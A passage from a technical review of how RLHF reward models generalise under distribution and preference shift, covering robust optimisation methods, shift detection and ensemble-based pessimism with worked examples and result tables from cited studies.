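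The remedy depends on whether the groups agree on the same pairs. If they do, one reward function suits both, and the company only needs comparisons on the new topics. If they disagree, no function of prompt and response can fit both. For example, if 80% of hobbyists but only 20% of pharmacists prefer answer A to answer B, and each group supplies half the judgements, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a predicted preference of 50%, which is wrong for both groups. More data of the same kind will not help.

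### Why a low training loss says little

Training loss is an average over the training distribution, and many reward functions can achieve the same average. Suppose that in every training pair, the chosen answer has one fewer error than the rejected answer and is 100 words longer. A reward function that subtracts a point for each error fits these pairs as well as one that adds a point for every 100 words, but the two rank a long answer full of errors and a short correct one in opposite orders. A large network can fit its training data in far more ways than these two, so reward models that agree in training can disagree when the distribution shifts.

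Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinite data cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain it. With one pair of responses per prompt, the data constrain only the gap between the two scores.

More preference data of the same kind won't necessarily help either. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound in which more comparisons can improve the fit on the training distribution, while comparisons closer to the policy's own responses can reduce the mismatch between that distribution and the one the policy produces.

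### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of prompt and response shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an open reward model trained on English summaries and machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a ranking is the Bradley-Terry probability that the response it scores higher is preferred. A well-calibrated model correctly ranks 80% of the pairs on which its confidence is 80%. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence.

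| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| translated | translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for translating the prompts. Some of the larger drop may come from the translation software, which can obscure the differences that made one summary better than the other.

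The small effect of translated prompts is partly worrying, because it may mean that the reward model barely uses the prompt. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. Whether a summary is good depends on the text it summarises, so a model that barely uses that text is probably scoring the summary on how it reads.

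When they corrupted the summaries instead, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident on slightly damaged text. With heavy corruption, confidence collapsed too, and calibration became better than on clean text. Good calibration alone doesn't show that the model is useful, since a model that guesses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The dangerous inputs are those close to the training data, which still look almost normal. The translated summaries were among these, with results similar to those at a corruption rate of about 15%.

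### Testing on other datasets

LeVine and colleagues studied one small model under artificial shifts. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used models of up to 8 billion parameters and six real preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset and tested on the others in the same category.

The study examined weak-to-strong training, in which a small teacher model learns from a dataset's own labels and then labels more pairs for a larger student. This imitates people supervising a model more capable than they are. The table shows accuracy for the study's Llama models.

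| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B teacher, trained on HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| 8B student, trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| 8B, trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, trained on the test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The student beats its teacher on the dataset it was trained on, but does little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Weak labels explain only a small part of this kind of failure. Over all 24 transfers from one dataset to another, students scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on the test dataset, and models trained on the first dataset's own labels still scored 5.2 points below it.

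Calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report, the 5.2-point average breaks down into 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, a Llama model trained on a different dataset, RAIL, ranked 96.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.3% for a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, so a test set may be easy even when it is unfamiliar to the model.

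In-distribution accuracy was also a poor predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. When Le and colleagues added a loss term that encourages confident predictions, the Llama student's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.9% on HelpSteer3 but rose from 54.4% to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the three shifts caused the errors. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The judges also differ, since people labelled both of those datasets, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. Some of the errors may therefore be real disagreements between judges, which better generalisation could not remove.

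Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset overwrites general features the model had already learned. To counter this, they penalised the squared distance between the student's hidden states (the network's internal vectors) and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty cut the average shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5 and lengthened a typical training run by about 14%. On the hardest transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with Qwen models, the student was still less accurate than its teacher, at 56.8% compared with 59.4%.

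### Hidden-state norms

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a more specific cause. The score is the product of the last layer's weight vector w and the final hidden state h:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖·‖ is a vector's length, or norm, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their training runs ‖w‖ stayed close to 1, so the network had to widen the gap between two scores by changing the hidden states. A wider gap always lowers the logistic loss, even for a pair that the model already ranks correctly. The hidden states of chosen and rejected responses duly moved further apart during training, and by increasingly uneven amounts.

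Hong and colleagues claim that the resulting dispersion of ‖h‖ is the main source of over-optimisation. They use the term for a reward model that keeps improving on familiar comparisons while it stagnates or gets worse on unfamiliar ones, which is not the same as a fall in gold reward under optimisation. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

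λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

To test it, they used an open reward model, ArmoRM, to produce the gold labels. They trained on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models. The four test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from the same 17 models or from four new ones. They measured accuracy on the first set and Kendall's τ on the other three. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order.

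They compared the method with the plain loss and three alternatives. A hinge loss stops widening the gap between chosen and rejected scores beyond a fixed margin. A margin-boosting loss pushes chosen scores up and rejected scores down harder than the plain loss does. A normalised loss divides the gap by √(r(chosen)² + r(rejected)²), so the overall size of the scores doesn't affect the loss. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were typical.

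| Loss | Both familiar (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New responses (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.848 | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.609 |
| with sum-to-zero | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| hinge | 0.846 | 0.683 | 0.621 | 0.610 |
| margin-boosting | 0.838 | 0.664 | 0.592 | 0.585 |
| normalised | 0.816 | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.551 |

Responses from new models again reduced accuracy more than new prompts did. When the results are converted into shares of correctly ranked pairs, the reward model trained with the plain loss scored 85% on familiar data, 84% on new prompts and 81% on new responses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 17 original models ranged from GPT-4 to Alpaca-7B, while the four new ones all had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The new models' responses may have been closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank even without distribution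 shift.

The sum-to-zero penalty gave the best result in 15 of 16 tests across four models, but the gains were small. When both prompts and responses were new, reward models trained with the penalty ranked at most 1.2 percentage points more pairs correctly than those trained with the plain loss. Hong and colleagues then trained one policy against a reward model trained with the penalty and another against one trained without it. The first policy's gold reward kept rising, while the second's stagnated in the second half of training.

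They also tried 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ in subtle ways. With λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones, which left overall accuracy at 70%. A policy trained against a regularised model (λ = 0.001) gave answers 39% shorter than one trained against the plain model and won slightly more often, 9.0% against 8.4% after adjusting for length. The plain model in both tests was another team's published checkpoint, so differences in training may explain part of the result.

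### Cause or association

The best evidence that dispersion causes poor generalisation comes from the margin-boosting loss. Hong and colleagues predicted that it would increase dispersion and so do worse than the plain loss, and it did worse in all 16 tests. The normalised loss provides only weak evidence against this explanation. It takes the size of the scores out of the loss, and it came last every time. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and needs only gentle control. But the normalised gap can never exceed √2, which caps every predicted preference at 80%, so this loss changes much more than the role of the norms.

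The penalty also does not work the way Hong and colleagues describe. It depends only on the sum of the scores in a batch, so a batch in which every chosen response scores 10 and every rejected one −10 incurs no penalty. They give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would shrink extreme scores, but that is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. Their penalty is the square of the average score, which pushes every score in the batch by the same amount. It mainly fixes the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, so if the experiments used the formula as printed, any effect on the spread of scores must have been indirect.

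*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. It shows that the size of a training update depends on the prediction error and on the distance between the two answers' hidden states. Two answers that differ by one fatal line of code have similar hidden states, so the pair produces only a weak update even when the model misranks it. Dividing each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average, improved accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, another benchmark. On this account, the problem is that the model learns too little from subtle pairs, and widely dispersed norms could be a by-product.

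An experiment that changed only the dispersion of norms could decide between the two explanations, but Hong and colleagues did not run one. Their results show that dispersion and poor generalisation occur together, and that the regulariser helps a little, but not that dispersion causes the poor generalisation.

### What a check at run time can detect

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human. LeVine and colleagues tested a simple detector, −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which uses only the two scores r₁ and r₂. Given one translated and one ordinary example, it identified the translated one 73% of the time when only the summaries were translated and 63% of the time when only the prompts were. Guessing would achieve 50%. An inherent weakness of the detector is that its output depends on the overall level of the two scores, which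 Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem with a model that takes both responses as input and predicts only the difference in reward. Its uncertainty grows as the features of a pair move away from those in the training data. Uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on the training dataset, and the most uncertain pairs were the most likely to be misranked. Sending those pairs to a stronger AI judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. But because uncertainty is computed from the network's own features, it will be low for a flawed response that has the same features as good training examples.

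No detector of this kind can find a pure preference shift. It computes its output from the prompt and the responses, whose distribution doesn't change, so its outputs have the same distribution before and after the shift and it can do no better than guess. It might flag the pharmacists' vocabulary, but it would do so even if they shared the hobbyists' tastes.

Only new judgements can reveal the change, and detecting a small change takes many of them. If a reward model used to agree with 75% of judgements, its agreement rate on a random sample of 100 new ones has a standard error of about 4 points, so a sample that size is just large enough to detect a fall to 65%. Detecting a fall to 72% would take about 1,000 judgements.

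## Training for the worst nearby data distribution

New judgements can reveal a change in preferences only after it has happened. Distributionally robust optimisation is meant to prepare a reward model in advance, by minimising the worst expected loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. If the model is later used on one of these distributions, its expected loss there cannot exceed that worst case. The distance measure determines which distributions are included.

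### Four ways to measure distance

Let p be the training distribution and q the one that the adversary picks.

| Distance | Definition | What the adversary can do within radius ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between q and p | move a share ρ of the probability, at the same cost wherever it goes |
| KL divergence | the average of ln(q/p) under q | make some examples more likely, at a cost that depends on the logarithm of q/p |
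| Chi-squared divergence | the average of (q/p − 1)² under p | the same, but large ratios cost much more |
| Wasserstein distance | the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn p into q | change the examples themselves |

For a training set of n comparisons, p is 1/n on each comparison and zero everywhere else. If q put any probability on a comparison outside the set, q/p would be infinite there, and so would the KL and chi-squared divergences. Within either ball, the adversary can therefore reweight the existing comparisons but cannot add new ones. A total variation ball does allow new comparisons in theory, but nobody has labels for them, so the algorithm of Mandal and colleagues also just reweights the existing data.

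Defining a Wasserstein ball requires a distance between examples, such as the distance between their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent text. In the simplest version, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary shift every example by 0.1 or a tenth of them by 1. The adversary could turn a question about Python into a question about Java even if the training data contain no Java. If two texts have similar embeddings but should have opposite labels, the adversary can turn one into the other while keeping the original label, which creates a wrongly labelled example.

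### A shift from chat to code

Suppose the training data are 90% chat and 10% code. Reward model A misranks 10% of chat comparisons and 40% of code comparisons, while B misranks 15% and 20%. The table shows their overall error rates as the share of code grows, along with each mixture's distance from the training mixture.

| Share of code | Errors, A | Errors, B | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
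|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 15.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 16% | 16% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 19% | 16.5% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 25% | 17.5% | 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 0.9 | 2.30 | 9 |

Ordinary training selects A. The two models tie when a tenth of the probability moves from chat to code, and B is better when more than that moves. A developer who sets the total variation radius above 0.1 therefore chooses B, which does 2.5 percentage points worse than A if the mixture never changes.

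The adversary in this example can change only the proportions of chat and code. If it could instead reweight individual comparisons, then with a radius of 0.1 it would move a tenth of the total probability from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones, whatever their topic. A's error rate would rise to 23% and B's to 25.5%, and A's would stay lower at larger radii until both reached 100%. The comparison is less simple under the logistic loss, which also depends on how badly a model misranks each pair. Still, an adversary that uses only individual losses has no particular reason to put more weight on code.

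Giving the adversary the group labels solves this problem. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, which amounts to letting the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. In the example, this means comparing 40% with 20%. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each sampled comparison, it multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by an exponential function of the loss, with the loss scaled up for small groups, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Groups with high accumulated losses therefore count for more in later updates.

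Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the same answer can receive different scores for hobby programmers and pharmacists. On global opinion survey data, the method improved results for the worst-off groups. They concede that guarding against every mixture may be too conservative, and also consider an objective that balances the worst case against the average.

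Many datasets have no group labels. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers them during training, and reports that a policy trained for the worst inferred group outperformed one trained with ordinary PPO.

### From a worst case to a set of weights

Searching through every distribution in a ball sounds hopeless, but for a KL ball the search reduces to finding one number. The derivation uses the inequality behind the earlier limit on gold reward: for any quantity f, its average under q is at most KL(q ‖ p) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under p. Let f be the loss divided by a positive number λ. Multiplying through by λ, and using the fact that KL(q ‖ p) is at most ρ inside the ball, gives

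E_q[loss] ≤ λρ + λ ln E_p[exp(loss/λ)].

This holds for every λ, so the worst-case loss is at most the smallest value of the right-hand side. To see that the adversary can reach this value, consider the distribution

q(i) = p(i) · exp(loss(i)/λ) / E_p[exp(loss/λ)].

Taking the logarithm of q/p and averaging it under q gives KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[loss]/λ − ln E_p[exp(loss/λ)]. If λ is such that this divergence equals ρ, rearranging the equation turns the inequality above into an equality. Therefore

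worst-case loss = min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ ln E_p[exp(loss/λ)].

If ρ is very large, no λ gives a divergence of exactly ρ. The adversary then puts all the probability on the examples with the highest loss, and the formula approaches that loss as λ goes to zero. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) proves the same result with 1/λ as the variable.

The formula for q has the same form as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the loss in place of the reward and λ in place of β. In training, one computes the losses in a batch, finds λ, and takes an ordinary gradient step with each example weighted by q.

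For example, a model might score a batch of four comparisons with a gap of 1 in each, ranking three pairs correctly and misranking the fourth. The loss is 0.31 on each correct pair and 1.31 on the misranked pair, for an average of 0.56. With λ = 1, the misranked pair gets e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of each correct pair. Its share of the total weight rises from 25% to 48%, and the weighted loss is 0.79. These weights are 0.12 nats from equal weights, so 0.79 is the worst-case loss for ρ = 0.12.

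The other reweighting balls produce different patterns. For the chi-squared ball, Jin and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is at most

mean loss + √ρ · (standard deviation of the losses),

and equals this as long as the corresponding weights are all non-negative. The weights then increase in a straight line with the loss instead of exponentially. With total variation, the adversary takes weight from the easiest examples and gives all of it to the single hardest one. In a batch of 16 with ρ = 0.2, the three easiest comparisons lose all their weight, the fourth loses a fifth of its own, and the hardest goes from 6% of the total to 26%.

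### Robust reward models

Mandal and colleagues used this total variation scheme to train reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. They tested the models on held-out Unified-Feedback comparisons and on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows accuracy for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary training corresponds to ρ = 0.

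| ρ | Unified-Feedback, 2B (unshifted) | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5% | 72.3% | 79.3% |
| 0.1 | 76.9% | 72.7% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 72.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.4 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 75.4% | 46.4% | 66.4% |

The best average gain under shift was 0.6 points, about one standard error, and the larger model gained nothing. The 2B model's reasoning score rose from 66.8% to 71.4% at ρ = 0.2, but its score on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. In one run with a finer breakdown, most of the reasoning gain came from a single mathematics subset, which rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while none of the six programming subsets changed by more than 5 points. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should help with reasoning.

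Large radii made training unstable. At ρ = 1.0, the hardest comparison in each batch receives all the weight. The 2B model's average over five runs at this radius had a standard error of 8.7 points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary training. A separately reported run at the same radius scored 73.4% on RewardBench. The unshifted results come from single runs, so their slow decline may understate the harm from large radii.

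### Robust policies

Mandal and colleagues applied the same idea to policy training by giving the most weight in PPO to the prompts on which the policy earned the least reward. With ρ = 0.1, the 2B policy matched standard PPO on Unified-Feedback, at 59.8%, and beat it on two unfamiliar benchmarks, by 68.1% to 66.9% and 61.6% to 59.9%. With ρ = 0.2, it did slightly worse than standard PPO on all three. The 7B policy's gains were far larger, up to 26 points, but its standard PPO baseline scored between 31% and 42%, where guessing should give about 50%, so the robust method may simply have avoided a failed training run.

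With DPO, the largest radius gave the best result on unshifted data, 64.5% compared with 60.9% for the standard method. Extra weight on hard comparisons probably caused this gain by helping the policy fit its own training distribution, since robustness to shift cannot explain an improvement on unshifted data.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* minimizes the worst-case DPO loss over a KL or Wasserstein ball around the training distribution. The KL version weights each comparison by exp(loss/τ) and fixes the temperature τ instead of the ball's radius, so the radius varies from batch to batch and is zero when all the losses are equal. Some experiments used τ = 0.005, which gives a comparison e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of one whose loss is 0.05 lower.

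The Wasserstein version relies on an approximation that holds for small radii and large datasets:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇loss‖²),

where ∇loss measures how fast the loss changes as one changes the example. Since nobody can change a word by an infinitesimal amount, an implementation can take the gradient with respect to the input embeddings instead. The training then discourages sensitivity to small changes in those vectors, which may not correspond to any actual change of wording.

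In a controlled test, small GPT-2 models learned from preferences that weighted fearful text at 0.9 and angry text at 0.1. The researchers then shifted the weight towards anger and measured the reward under each new mixture. Standard DPO did best close to the training mixture and got much worse as the preferences moved away from it. The reward for both robust versions stayed steady across the range.

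They also trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on standard capability benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version with τ = 0.01 scored 0.75 on instruction following and 0.22 on mathematics, while standard DPO scored 0.62 and 0.03. The KL version did worse on multi-step reasoning over long stories, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.44 for standard DPO. The comparison does not include the starting model's scores, so the robust version may have only preserved mathematical ability that standard DPO destroyed, rather than improved it.

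### New responses in every round

The methods based on DPO learn from a fixed dataset. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* samples new responses as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores both. The new policy π then minimises

((1/η) · [ln(π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π_t(y₂))] − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])²,

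where π_t is the current policy and η sets the size of the step. The first bracket comes from the same algebra as DPO, with the current policy as the reference. The robust version minimises the worst expected value of this squared error over a ball around the current round's data.

To test it under shift, the researchers trained policies on HelpSteer2 prompts and evaluated them on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, which they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

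| Training | No ball | Wasserstein | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1B | 72.1 | 73.5 | 74.1 | – |
| Regression, 1B | 73.8 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| DPO, 8B | 72.9 | 74.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Regression, 8B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The robust versions do better in every row, by 1.3 to 3.5 points, and each figure has a reported uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.6 points. This is the most consistent evidence for the approach, but the measure uses responses already in the dataset, so it does not show whether the policy itself writes better text. A second test of preference shift, which repeated the experiment with fear and anger, did measure the policy's own text. The non-robust methods earned high rewards at the training mixture, but their rewards fell steadily as preferences changed. The chi-squared version was the most stable.

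### Reweighting parts of a response

Jin and colleagues apply the adversary to pieces of responses. They start from reinforced token optimisation (RTO), a form of PPO that rewards individual tokens with the help of a DPO-trained model. They split each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting where the policy gave the next token a probability below 5%, and reweight the spans by their average PPO loss. When an update begins, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, an estimate of how much better it did than expected. The adversary therefore emphasises the spans that did worse than expected.

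They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The first row below is from a separate run trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and tested on new problems from the same set.

| Test | Shift | RTO | KL version | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on it | none | 80.2% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | small | 73.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
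| GSM8K in Spanish | language | 66.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| MATH-500 | harder problems | 18.0% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 26.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

The robust versions lose at most 0.4 points on unshifted data and took 16% to 17% longer to train. But their largest gain in the main experiment is on the test closest to the training data, which is not what one would expect from robustness to shift. The robust runs also used half the initial KL penalty of the RTO run and collected twice as many responses at a time. Each result comes from a single training run. On one programming benchmark, MBPP, both robust versions beat RTO by more than 8 points, but so did plain supervised fine-tuning, so most of that gain may just recover what RTO had lost.

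Treating whole responses as single spans lowered the chi-squared version's MATH-500 score from 22.4% to 18.6%. This supports splitting responses into spans, though each score again comes from one run.

### What the guarantees cover

Mandal and colleagues prove that, for a reward function that is linear in fixed features, their algorithm comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss. The algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² and batches of roughly 1/ε² comparisons. The batches have to be large because the worst case within a batch of n comparisons differs from the worst case over the whole dataset by an amount that shrinks like √(ln n/n), a factor that is still 0.42 at n = 16.

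*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* bounds the error in the learned parameters for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation. The bound shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Robustness does not seem to require this slower rate, because *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* obtains n^(−1/2) for its own Wasserstein and KL versions. The second paper also points out a gap in the earlier proof, which applies a bound for one fixed set of parameters to parameters that depend on the data.

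The faster rate requires that, in every round and for every distribution in the ball, the two responses differ in all the directions the features can represent. A policy that has begun to give nearly the same answer every time produces pairs that hardly differ, so this assumption becomes less plausible as optimisation proceeds.

These results show how close training comes to the best solution for a given ball, but not whether the ball contains the distribution the model will be used on.

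### Is the radius a guess?

Performance in the experiments depended on the radius. For the 2B reward model, a total variation radius of 0.2 did no harm, but a radius of 0.4 lowered its score by 11 points. RewardBench accuracy with a chi-squared ball was 74.5% at a radius of 0.2 and 67.5% at 0.3, though these were single runs on a slightly different training set. Mandal and colleagues identified the best radius from the test results, which a developer facing an unknown shift cannot do.

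A radius over known groups is easier to justify. If a company expects code to make up at most a quarter of its traffic, the total variation radius in the example above should be 0.15. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, extend this idea with separate radii for the mixture of groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. A developer can then guard against new topics without also assuming that the labels are unreliable. Each radius is easier to interpret, but the developer has to choose three of them.

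### Hard examples and wrong labels

A comparison can have a high loss because it is difficult or because somebody mislabelled it, and its weight rises in either case. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly with a score gap of 3, but 10% of the labels are wrong. The loss is 0.05 on correctly labelled pairs and 3.05 on the others. With λ = 1, each wrong label gets about 20 times (e³) the weight of a right one. The wrong labels then make up 69% of the total weight, so training pushes the model away from correct rankings.

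Group weights reduce the problem because they depend on average losses, which a few wrong labels barely change. They do not help if one group's labels are noisier than the others', since that group gains weight even when the model can learn nothing more from it.

Another reply is to let the adversary change only the labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that developers can observe and control the prompts and responses they collect, whereas noise in human preferences persists however much data they gather. Jian and Yang's label ball shows what such an adversary does. If it may flip each label with probability ρ, it does so only where the model agrees with the label, because a flip elsewhere would lower the loss. Flipping the label on a pair with a positive score gap m raises the logistic loss by exactly m, so the worst-case loss is

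−ln σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.1, training stops widening the reward gap once the model assigns the preference 90% probability. Misranked pairs keep their ordinary loss, so wrong labels gain no extra influence.

### Can the ball contain the policy's own shift?

The balls in these experiments are small compared with the changes that optimisation causes. The KL version of Jin and colleagues uses a radius of 0.01 nats, which in the chat-and-code example would raise the share of code from 10% to about 14.5%. Best-of-16 moves a policy up to 1.8 nats from its reference. Enlarging a KL ball around a fixed dataset would not help, because the ball contains only reweightings of the existing examples. Jian and Yang's three radii also leave out the shift that optimisation causes, because they hold the distribution of responses fixed. Reward models tend to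 lose more accuracy on unfamiliar responses than on unfamiliar prompts.

The online regression method best addresses this objection because it draws a new ball around the policy's own responses in every round, so the policy never has to move far from the centre. But the scores still come from the same reward model. The analysis assumes that the difference between two scores equals the true difference plus noise that averages zero for any given pair. A reward model that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption, and reweighting its scores cannot correct them. Protecting against that error requires new labels or a worst case over reward functions.

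## Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Pessimism lowers a response's reward in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty about it, and is meant to guard against errors that reweighting cannot correct. A single reward model outputs one score with no measure of uncertainty, so developers often train an ensemble and use the disagreement among its scores as that measure. The scores tend to be close together on familiar responses and further apart on unfamiliar ones.

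There are three common ways to turn the scores r₁, …, r_K of K models into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a constant that the developer picks.

The mean applies no penalty for disagreement, so a policy can still exploit one model's error. If one of five models overrates a response by 10, the mean rises by 2. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it may also give a low reward to a good response that one model underrates. With a moderate λ, the variance rule is more pessimistic than the mean and less pessimistic than the minimum.

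### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single worst case. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p puts probability 1/K on each model's score. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays for the change in KL divergence:

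min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

The inequality that solved the KL ball over training data also solves this problem. Setting the quantity f in that inequality to −r/β, multiplying by −β (which reverses the inequality) and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ≥ −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The two sides are equal when Q is proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards the low scores. The pessimistic reward is therefore

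−β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula reduces to the mean. As β goes to zero, the pessimistic reward approaches the minimum score. The average of exp(−r/β) over K models lies between exp(−min/β)/K and exp(−min/β), so the pessimistic reward always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β ln K.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward is exactly

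μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose five models give a suspect response the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and a steady response the scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The suspect response's scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5.

| Rule | Suspect response | Steady response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | −1.42 | 0.90 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 1 | −1.50 | 0.90 |
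| Exact formula, β = 0.1 | −2.84 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 0.1 | −24.00 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | −3.00 | 0.80 |

Only the mean picks the suspect response over the steady one. The exact formula would too if β were above about 21.

The variance of 5 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do. Dividing by K gives 4, and the Gaussian formula then gives −1 at β = 1.

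Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian formula as the default because five scores give little information about the finer shape of p. They give little information about the variance either, since the estimate from five normally distributed scores has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues present the formula as a way to avoid tuning λ, since β is already the coefficient of the KL penalty in policy training. But β is often small. At β = 0.01 the formula sets λ to 50, and even at β = 0.1 the suspect response's final score is far below the lowest of its five scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this excess and note that the penalties on the policy and the adversary can have different coefficients, but a developer who separates them has to tune a constant again.

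### The case for the mean

Uncertainty about the reward is not by itself a reason to lower it. Hahami and colleagues show that another standard approach, which treats the policy as a Bayesian update and averages over the uncertain reward, gives the same formula with the signs reversed, β ln E_p[exp(r/β)]. This raises the reward of uncertain responses. With β = 1, the suspect response would score 1.78.

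If an ensemble's distribution p described the true reward correctly, its mean would be the right score for maximising expected quality, because a policy's expected reward depends on p only through that mean. Aouad and colleagues studied such an ideal proxy, and optimising it never did harm. Pessimism can therefore improve average quality only if the mean is too high where the models disagree, which has to be tested by experiment.

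### Ensembles against a gold reward

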